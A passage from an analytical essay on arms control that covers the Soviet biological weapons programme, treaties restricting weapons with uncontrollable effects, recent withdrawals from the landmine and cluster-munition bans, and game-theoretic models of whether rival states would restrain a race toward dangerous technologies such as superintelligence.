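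Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The CIA had kept 100 grams of anthrax and some shellfish toxin despite Nixon's orders, and the Senate committee investigating the agency held hearings on this in 1975. Wampler suggests that such revelations helped motivate the Soviet programme. Biopreparat was already about two years old, so they can't have started it, but they would have supported existing suspicions. Permission to study offensive techniques for defensive purposes made those suspicions hard to disprove. Inspections might have helped both sides, though given Kissinger's remark about telling offence from defence, they probably would not have removed all doubt.

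In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological warfare programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The victims were the state's own citizens, and most had been in a narrow band downwind. If the facility had released smallpox, which spreads from person to person, the outbreak might have spread beyond that area.

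The leak caused the kind of harm that the self-interest route predicts, but the Soviet government continued its programme for another decade. Secrecy may have weakened the lesson, since few Soviet citizens knew what had happened and the officials who knew had reason to hide it. A leak of a contagious agent might also have had more effect on policy than this one, which killed 66 people and then ended.

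The danger may have restrained the Soviet Union from using the weapons. The American interdepartmental group predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union's own vulnerability would weigh heavily against its starting biological warfare, and there is no confirmed case of a Soviet biological attack in the decades that followed. But the BWC also bans possession, and the United States gave up its weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. The germs had the same biological properties in both countries, so those properties don't explain the difference. Neither does the availability of a substitute, since both countries had nuclear weapons. Having nuclear weapons made renunciation easier for Nixon, but he also had a sceptical scientific committee, a public controversy and a defence secretary who wanted to get rid of the germs. Soviet leaders could have given up the weapons almost as easily, but they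 faced much less pressure at home and had no inspectors to fear.

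## What treaties have done about weapons with uncontrollable effects

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is one of several treaties about weapons whose effects are hard to control. Most of the others require less. Some govern only how states use the weapon, and others let states keep it if they design it with a way to make it harmless. These treaties rest on a general rule of international humanitarian law (IHL) that covers every weapon, including those not yet invented.

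### The general rule

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as indiscriminate if:

- (a) the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target;
- (b) it uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at such a target; or
- (c) it uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

Clause (c) puts the uncontrollable-effects argument into law. States adopted the article by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, France cast the vote against because it thought such complex wording would hamper a country defending itself against an invader. France later ratified the protocol without reserving its position on the article. The ICRC regards the definition as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty, and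 found no official practice contrary to it.

Rule 71 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law prohibits "the use of weapons which are by nature indiscriminate", as quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

Clause (c) forbids effects that nobody can limit as the law requires but, as the ICRC admits, doesn't specify what the law requires. The ICRC fills this gap with state practice, which suggests that the clause covers weapons whose effects are "uncontrollable in time and space" and likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its example, taken from a US Air Force pamphlet, is biological weapons, and few other weapons fit the description so clearly. When states wrote rules on landmines in 1980 and 1996, their definition of an indiscriminate attack included clauses (a) and (b) but not (c).

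A lawful weapon can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. If a soldier fires a rifle blindly into a village, the attack is illegal, but the rifle remains lawful because other soldiers can aim it. The law can punish the soldier. A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is unlawful no matter who uses it, so the law has to apply to the weapon itself.

To tell the two apart, the ICRC asks whether armies could use the weapon lawfully in all of its normal or expected circumstances. An army might lawfully release a germ against a garrison alone on a remote island, but that would not be enough for the germ to pass, since armies would not normally use it there. This test is stricter than the simple version of the legal route, in which a weapon passes if it has one lawful use. However, governments mostly review their own weapons, and they can disagree about what counts as normal.

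Even a court may find it hard to judge a weapon separately from how it is used. In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb and killed seven people. The following year the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether cluster bombs were legal, in its case against the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić, although no treaty yet banned them. In 2007 the tribunal found the Orkan to be an indiscriminate weapon, but partly because Martić's forces had fired it from a distance at which it was less accurate than at shorter range.

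### How states dealt with particular weapons

Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, points out that international humanitarian law bans few weapons in all circumstances. States have usually negotiated separate rules for particular weapons that worried them.

| Treaty | What users could not control | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 Hague Convention VIII | Sea mines that drift | Mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them |
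| 1925 Geneva Protocol | Gas clouds and disease | No use in war, but states may keep stocks |
| 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty | Radioactive fallout | No tests in the air, in space or under water |
| 1977 Environmental Modification Convention | Artificial storms, floods and similar effects | No hostile use above a certain scale |
| 1996 amended protocol on mines | Landmines that outlast the fighting | Fences, monitoring and time limits |
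| 1997 Mine Ban Treaty | The same, for mines that a person sets off | Complete ban |
| 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions | Bomblets that scatter and fail to explode | Complete ban, with some designs excluded |

The 1907 rules on sea mines address control most directly. An anchored mine has to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and an unanchored one within an hour of its user losing control of it. The rules therefore allow navies to keep mines, but only while they control them. This depends on each mine having a working mechanism to disarm it, and navies without such mines promised only to convert their old ones as soon as possible, with no deadline. The rules were meant to prevent live mines from drifting, as they have across the Black Sea since 2022.

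The preamble to the 1925 protocol appeals to the condemnation of the civilised world and doesn't mention that gas had drifted over the armies that released it in the preceding war. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they kept their stocks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 even though it had joined the protocol. States did not ban the possession of chemical weapons until 1993, when armies could already deliver gas in shells and rockets, which they could aim much better than the cylinders at Loos. The rules on gas became stricter as the weapon became easier to control, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the uncontrollable-effects argument.

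Containment is central to the 1963 test ban, which allowed underground nuclear tests only if no radioactive debris left the territory of the country conducting them. Fallout from tests in the air reached the testing countries' own citizens, so the American, Soviet and British governments had a selfish reason to stop it. But they kept testing underground, and the United States conducted more underground tests after the treaty than tests of all kinds before it. Once governments could contain the fallout, the argument against uncontrollable effects gave them no further reason to stop testing. France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

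During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds over Laos, hoping that rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The 1977 convention on environmental modification forbids the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes if their effects on another party are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. These thresholds measure the size of the effect rather than how well the user can control it, so the convention might allow a small, badly aimed rainstorm while forbidding even a perfectly aimed artificial earthquake. States also gave up little by accepting the ban, because no army had a reliable way of making earthquakes or steering hurricanes.

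### Built-in control or a complete ban

These treaties tend to either ban a whole class of weapon or allow it on condition that users build in some control, such as a self-destruct mechanism, a time limit or a marked area. With landmines, states tried requiring built-in controls first.

States negotiated rules on mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework that works by consensus. They adopted its first protocol on mines in 1980, soon judged it too weak, and amended it in 1996. The amended version requires armies to fence and monitor minefields to protect civilians, and limits how long some mines may stay active. At least 90% of mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain on the ground after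 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120 days.

Ten live mines are far better than 10,000, but a farmer can't tell which ten are live. A mine that has switched itself off looks like one that hasn't, so a clearance team has to treat every mine as live before anyone can plough the field. The protocol also allows mines without a self-destruct mechanism inside a fenced and guarded area, but an army that is losing ground may leave that area unguarded. Even the newest mechanisms sometimes fail. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief from a defence think tank in Estonia, accepts that these mechanisms can never completely remove the risk to civilians.

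The CCW talks produced only modest limits because the states that used mines most would not agree to more, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to bypass the CCW, which worked by consensus, and return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. 122 countries did so in December 1997. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land.

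The 1996 rules had not yet come into force when those countries signed. They judged built-in control by its record under the weaker 1980 protocol and by the likely failings of the new one, so nobody can be sure how well the new rules would have worked if every army had followed them. But the rules could work only if armies followed them, and a neighbour can't tell from across the border whether the fuses in a minefield will switch themselves off. Under a total ban, by contrast, any mine an army holds is evidence of a violation.

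The ban has had a large effect. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared every known minefield. The ban also seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used anti-personnel mines only once in the decades after 1997, in Afghanistan in 2002. Russia, however, kept the world's largest stock.

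The treaty bans only mines that a person sets off. Anti-vehicle mines are still legal, although they can stay in the ground just as long and can destroy a bus as easily as an army truck, so persistence alone cannot explain why states banned one kind and not the other. The ICRC's explanation is that the law often protects people more strongly than objects. The number of people anti-personnel mines had killed and maimed probably mattered too, as did armies' wish to keep a weapon that stops tanks.

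The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions combines a ban with a standard of control. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The convention bans these weapons, but its definition excludes any with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. States set this standard so high that most existing designs failed it, but manufacturers can still make weapons that meet it. The ICRC thinks such rules could guide limits on autonomous weapons.

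### Nuclear weapons and blinding lasers

Nuclear weapons show that uncontrollable effects are not enough to bring about a ban. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that their destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time". It also described the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets as an "intransgressible" principle of customary law, as the ICRC recounts. These two findings look like the premises of the legal route, but the court did not draw the full conclusion from them. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this holding, and it passed on the president's casting vote.

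Britain argued before the court that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. The judges said they lacked a sufficient basis to decide whether this was right. Their hesitation is easier to understand for a small bomb at sea than for an attack on a city, so the legal case for a ban depends heavily on which uses count as normal. Another obstacle to a ban is that Britain and France ratified Additional Protocol I on the understanding that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons.

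In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The ICRC says progress has been lacking because military powers are reluctant to give up a weapon before their potential adversaries do. Nuclear weapons also remain useful as a threat.

States have also banned a weapon whose effects can be controlled. A laser beam goes where the soldier points it and stops when the soldier switches it off, but in October 1995 states agreed on a CCW protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. They objected to the injury, since IHL also forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. At the same conference they failed to agree on stronger rules for landmines, which were much harder to control and had already injured many more people.

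The ICRC thinks the ban on blinding lasers succeeded because it came before armies had fielded them, and it gives the same explanation for an 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets. No army had to remove blinding lasers from its plans or replace them. Armies also remained free to develop lasers for use against equipment. A ban on mines had neither advantage, since armies had relied on mines for decades.

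Lack of control is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban. It may make a ban more likely, but these cases can't show by how much, because states also considered how badly a weapon injured people and how much they wanted the weapon.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The landmine and cluster-munition bans have recently faced a harder test. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons in Ukraine, and several of its neighbours have decided they need them too.

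Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. In its notice, published in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the government wrote that it had signed in 2008 hoping the rest of the region would follow, but that this had not happened. It wanted a "full spectrum of defensive tools". It also argued that greater precision and self-destruct features had reduced the danger to civilians.

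The last of these reasons, the case for built-in control, is weaker than it seems because the convention already permits designs that meet its strict standard. Lithuania had to leave only if it wanted weapons that fall short of that standard. Such weapons may still be safer than older cluster bombs, but the states that wrote the convention had considered these improvements and chosen a higher threshold.

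The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 March 2025. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025). The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

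Their reasons were mostly military. Estonia expected mines to have "a considerable role" in restricting the movement of invading forces, according to the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). Latvia, which had destroyed its last stocks in 2010, wrote in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that no alternative could replace the defence that mines provide together with other weapons. Finland wanted to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare", according to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025). Neither these three governments nor Poland's argued in their notices that mines had become easier to control.

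The war in Ukraine supports the military case for mines. After Ukraine recaptured more than 6,000 square kilometres in 2022, Russia built a defensive line over 800 kilometres long with dense minefields. Delval and Rogers say this line played a significant part in stopping the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. The defence also relied on trenches, artillery and drones, so mines were only partly responsible. But mines slow an advance and steer attackers towards places where artillery can hit them, even when the attackers have mine-clearing equipment.

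Poland gave a different reason. In the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), it complained that hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Polish mines are mainly a way to slow Russian soldiers, and they would do that equally well if Russia had no mines of its own. Poland might therefore have left even if Russia had joined, although its complaint suggests otherwise. An invasion of the five countries had become more likely, and a treaty with more members would not by itself have reduced that risk.

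The treaty's rules may have encouraged them to leave early. A country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. This rule is meant to stop governments from leaving just when mines become most tempting, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave beforehand. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's position helps explain its neighbours' decisions. Ukraine could not withdraw, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this hard to accept, because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. According to Abramson, the other parties rejected the suspension at their meeting that December.

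The five countries say they will still obey IHL. If anti-personnel mines were indiscriminate by nature, the customary rule would forbid their use even after a country left the treaty. So the withdrawals imply that these governments believe they can use mines lawfully. Under the Baltic states' defence plans, soldiers would lay anti-personnel mines only once fighting had begun. That would spare civilians in peacetime, but soldiers would have to lay and record the minefields in a hurry.

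The defenders would lay most of these mines on their own territory. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the mines could harm the countries' own citizens more than their enemies. Children made up 37% of the casualties recorded worldwide in 2023 for which the victim's age was known. The mines therefore do endanger their owners, as the self-interest route requires. The five governments accepted this danger because they feared an invasion more, and because a public decision to use mines might help to deter one. Human Rights Watch agrees that the withdrawals were largely a signal of resolve, which makes the minefields themselves seem less necessary.

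The decisions were more than symbolic, though, because Finland, Lithuania and Poland have planned to produce mines again. Overton (2026) criticises the scale of the Finnish programme in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*. The United States has loosened its policy too. In December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American forces' use of mines and let commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" ones, which the treaty bans even though they stop working after a set time.

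The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 member countries, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The five countries that left have not proposed to acquire biological weapons, which would do little to defend a border. But CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026) reports that Lithuania's parliamentary parties agreed in July 2026 on a plan to lift the country's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons.

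## When shared danger keeps rivals from building a weapon

The United States renounced germ weapons but the Soviet Union kept them, even though a weapon that endangers its owner should be easy to give up. How much a state loses by giving up a weapon depends on what the state could gain from it, what a rival could do with it, and how likely it is to go wrong. A simple model shows how these factors interact.

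### A model with two states

Two rival states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a dangerous system. Each builder independently loses control with probability *p*. If one or both lose control, each state suffers a loss of *L*, counted once because the catastrophe happens only once. If only one state builds and it keeps control, it gains *G* and its defeated rival loses *D*. If neither builds, or both build and keep control, each gets 0.

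Suppose the rival abstains. A state that also abstains gets 0, and a state that builds expects (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Abstaining is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Now suppose the rival builds. A state that abstains expects −(1 − *p*)*D* − *pL*. If it builds too, it avoids catastrophe only when both keep control, so it expects −[1 − (1 − *p*)²]*L*, which equals −*pL* − *p*(1 − *p*)*L*. The term −*pL* is the danger from the rival's system. It is there either way, so it cancels. Abstaining is better when *p*(1 − *p*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or:

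*p* > *D*/*L*

With *G* = 10, *D* = 30 and *L* = 100, the thresholds are about 9% and 30%. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real weapon. The table gives one state's expected payoff at three levels of risk.

| What happens | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 4.5 | −12 | −34 |
| Only its rival builds | −33.5 | −44 | −58 |
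| Both build | −9.75 | −36 | −64 |

If the risk is below 9%, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. At 5%, both therefore build and each expects a payoff of −9.75, although each would get 0 if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Between 9% and 30%, a state prefers to abstain if its rival abstains and to build if its rival builds. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, and the trust required varies a lot within the range. At 20%, a state should abstain unless it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to build. At 10%, abstaining gains it only 1 if the rival abstains and loses it 18 if the rival builds, so it should build if it thinks its rival is even 6% likely to do so. A treaty with verification helps most in this range because inspectors can make each state more confident that its rival is abstaining, though near the bottom of the range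 they would have to be very reliable.

Above 30%, each state abstains without a treaty, even if it expects its rival to build.

Below 9%, inspections alone do not help, because a state still wants to build even when it knows its rival is abstaining. The treaty would also need a penalty. At 5%, a state would gain 4.5 by breaking the treaty, so a certain penalty of 5 would deter it. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 9. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly warns that AI agreements that rely on verification alone could become unstable and dangerous if a state might risk catastrophe for a chance at decisive advantage.

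The American decision of 1969 fits the top range. The nuclear arsenal made both *G* and *D* small, which kept the thresholds so low that even a modest danger to the owner exceeded both.

The model also implies that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe if the states are already racing, but can raise it if they are abstaining. Suppose *p* is 20% and the two states trust each other enough to abstain, so there is no risk of catastrophe. If researchers then cut *p* to 5%, both states build, and the risk rises to almost 10%. If the states had already been racing at 20%, the same research would have cut the risk from 36% to almost 10%.

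### When states disagree about the danger

So far both states have used the same *p*. Suppose instead that one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%. The first builds regardless of what its rival does. The second would have abstained if it trusted its rival to abstain, but it knows its rival will build, and 20% is below its second threshold, so it builds too. By its own estimate, it has joined a race with a 36% chance of catastrophe. If it had put *p* at 40%, it would have abstained and the first state would have built alone. Either way, one optimistic state is enough to prevent mutual restraint. Verification doesn't help, because that state isn't building out of fear that its rival will cheat.

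A state may also think its rival is more careless than it is, but in this model that belief doesn't affect its choice. The rival's carelessness matters only if the rival builds, and then the danger from the rival's system is present whatever the state does. Both thresholds therefore depend only on a state's estimate of its own chance of losing control. If each government trusts its own engineers and considers the other side reckless, both may build while sincerely warning about the danger of the race.

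Shared evidence could help more than inspections in such a case, especially if each side's experts had checked it themselves. How large *p* is for advanced AI is a separate question, but even an accurate estimate would not produce restraint if only one government believed it.

### Defeat as bad as catastrophe

If *D* is at least as large as *L*, the second threshold is 100% or more, and a state won't abstain while its rival builds, however great the danger. Mutual restraint is still possible because the first threshold doesn't depend on *D*, but the states must trust each other more. At *p* = 20%, raising *D* from 30 to 100 lowers the suspicion a state can tolerate from 60% to about 16%.

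*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of this reasoning in which the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, since 10% is less than 20%. The conclusion depends heavily on how bad Chinese dominance would be. If it were only 30% as bad as a loss of control, and China also had a 10% chance of losing control, the expected harm from not building would be 7.4 on a scale where loss of control is 100. The expected harm from building would be 10, before counting any gain from winning.

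Some people consider human extinction worse than defeat by a rival. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. A government that puts its own survival first may see no difference, because it would be gone in both cases.

Katzke and Futerman still expect cooperation to be possible. They start from two assumptions that people who favour a race also make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and put survival first. From these they derive three dangers. A rival might attack before the project was finished. Control might fail, because only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop safeguards. And whoever controlled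 the system at home might become too powerful for democracy to survive. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. (Their table has this meaning only if each cell lists the second player's payoff first.)

The argument works against someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be overwhelming but ignores the danger this implies. But Katzke and Futerman also say that a "non-negligible" chance of these disasters is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That doesn't hold in the two-state model, where both states still build at a 5% risk of catastrophe, which is hardly negligible.

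Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman produced the first formal model of the AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and both choose *s* = 0.9. The weaker team can win by cutting its safety below 0.7, which gives the stronger team a reason to cut its own. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, so for any team a disaster is never worse than complete defeat.

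The risk in that model rises with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about one another's capabilities. The last result is awkward for arms control because a team might learn from treaty inspections that it is slightly behind, and it would then know exactly how much safety to give up.

### Leaders who bear little of the loss

The people who run a state decide whether it builds the weapon. If they bear only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe but all of *G* and *D*, then *L* is effectively 10 for them. The first threshold rises from 9% to 50%, and the second rises to 300%, which no probability can reach. At a risk of 20%, they would build even if they trusted their rival completely.

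This requires the leaders to escape the catastrophe but not the defeat. If they are equally sheltered from everything, *G*, *D* and *L* all shrink together and the thresholds don't change. So the kind of catastrophe matters. Nobody escapes human extinction, but a government might survive an accident that killed thousands of its citizens, especially if it could hide the cause, which is easier than hiding a defeat in war. Soviet officials tried to hide the cause after anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk.

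Leaders may also have personal reasons to want superintelligence. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that rapid progress to superintelligence could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. An elderly ruler who believed this might accept a risk that most younger citizens would reject.

### Whether a second builder adds danger

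The second threshold exists because a second builder adds a separate risk of catastrophe. If both states use the same methods and share the same flaw, like drones with the same software, they may both lose control or both keep it. In that case, a state that joins its rival leaves the chance of catastrophe at *p* and avoids defeat, so it always builds if it expects its rival to. However large *L* is, neither state will hold back alone, and each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

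*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches the same result from a different assumption. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace of developing AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, which is worth *A* to the first country and *B* to the second. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country whose rival accelerates will lose *c* anyway, so it might as well accelerate too.

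Let *x* be the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*, and a coordination game, in which trust can sustain restraint, if it is smaller. For example, if *x* is 20% and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, the shared cost *c* must exceed 30 for restraint to be possible. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared belief that the danger exceeds the prize, and some way of checking. But their model assumes that both countries start with the same beliefs, so it can't show what happens when they disagree. It also assumes that someone develops AGI in either case, so it covers slowing down but not abstaining.

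The LessWrong post assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, because it could stop any later one. Its author derives the two-state model's first threshold but not its second. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash's claim is true only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The author adds in a comment that if a loser's system could also cause the catastrophe, there is again a range in which each side abstains unilaterally.

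*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) probably has the published model closest to the two-state model. Each state races or pauses, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how large the winner's advantage is, how far ahead one state is, and how uncertain the technology is. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a state will pause when its rival pauses if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If its rival races, the catastrophe must be at least 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the paper's measure of uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

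Roussel and colleagues also find that if the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races. The leader can be careful because it may win anyway, while the laggard's only chance of winning is to take the risk. Anyone proposing a treaty would then mostly have to persuade the laggard.

In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, it wins safely. This is part of why pausing while a rival races can be worthwhile. It also means that the "moratorium" is a slower and safer race, which is easier for a state to accept than giving up the technology for good.

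Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause may be closer to being met, because concern about losing control has grown. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These show that people are paying attention to the danger, but not that any government fears it more than losing to a rival. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check their reading of the polls carefully.

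Less hopeful models tend to value the danger differently. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Pausing therefore makes a state less secure, so every state races. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so increasing the danger could not change this result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes one, and concludes that fear of coming second can make players race however large the catastrophe would be. In the two-state model, this happens if each state expects the other to build and a second builder adds no danger, though states that trusted each other could still abstain.

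### Races that unfold over time

Real developers can change their minds as they watch one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

They find the same three ranges. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) and lasting restraint is not. At medium risk, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria. At high risk, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. The boundaries between the ranges depend on how much a firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. If a firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate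 of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the boundaries on their measure of risk are 0.5 and 1.

Secrecy matters most in the middle range of risk. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay. In most of that range, restraint holds only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival responds. At high risk, restraint can hold however long the delay is.

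Faster safety research favours restraint in this model, though it can have the opposite effect in the two-state model. This is because a careful firm is still allowed to develop at the pace of safety, so it gives up less as that pace increases. A treaty that let capabilities rise with safety could therefore be more stable than a flat ban. However, the model assumes that firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took account of harm to society.

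Faster detection does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. With too little trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, but with more trust, two rational firms can agree to stop together. If each would quickly learn whether the other had stopped, however, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmation, and then neither stops. In one example, this temptation destroys the agreement at a certain detection speed, and cooperation becomes possible again only when detection is about four times faster than that. A firm can then risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

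Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because both countries still have ordinary economic benefits to protect and time to punish the other for cheating. The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

All of these models assume rational players. The best experimental evidence on shared catastrophes comes from research on climate policy. In a typical game, each member of a group has some money and can spend part of it on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group spends less than a set amount in total, everyone suffers a large loss.

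Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about a threshold and the loss from crossing it. When players knew where the threshold was, cooperation to avoid it was "virtually assured", and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold was.

An invented example shows why. Suppose ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units to avert a disaster. Each unit costs 1, and the disaster would cost every country 20. If the other nine have cut 90 units, the last country can spend 10 to save 20, so it does. Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with equal probability. One more unit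 then reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves the country making the cut only 0.2 on average and costs it 1. The ten countries together would save 2, more than the cut costs, but no single country has a reason to make it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Whether cooperation collapses depends on how wide the uncertainty is. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line, with cooperation succeeding when uncertainty was below it and failing when uncertainty was above it. Their players' behaviour strongly supported the prediction. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several such experiments and reports that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. Players who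 knew the threshold also tended to contribute what they had pledged, while those who didn't know it contributed less than they had pledged.

Nobody knows at what level of capability, if any, an AI system would escape control, so the uncertain version is the closer match. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each of two states, and each step in capability brings 1.5 units of benefit to the state that takes it. If both know which step would cause the catastrophe, neither takes it. If it is equally likely to be any of the next hundred, the first step carries an expected harm of only 1 to the state taking it, so that state goes ahead, even though the expected harm to both states together is 2, which exceeds the benefit. If the state keeps reasoning this way, it will stop only after about a third of the steps, having accepted a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

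In the climate games, disaster happens if too few players contribute, while an AI catastrophe might need only one builder. This makes an AI catastrophe harder to prevent, because a single defector can undo everyone else's restraint. But an AI race may also involve fewer players, and two governments can watch each other more closely than ten or a hundred can.

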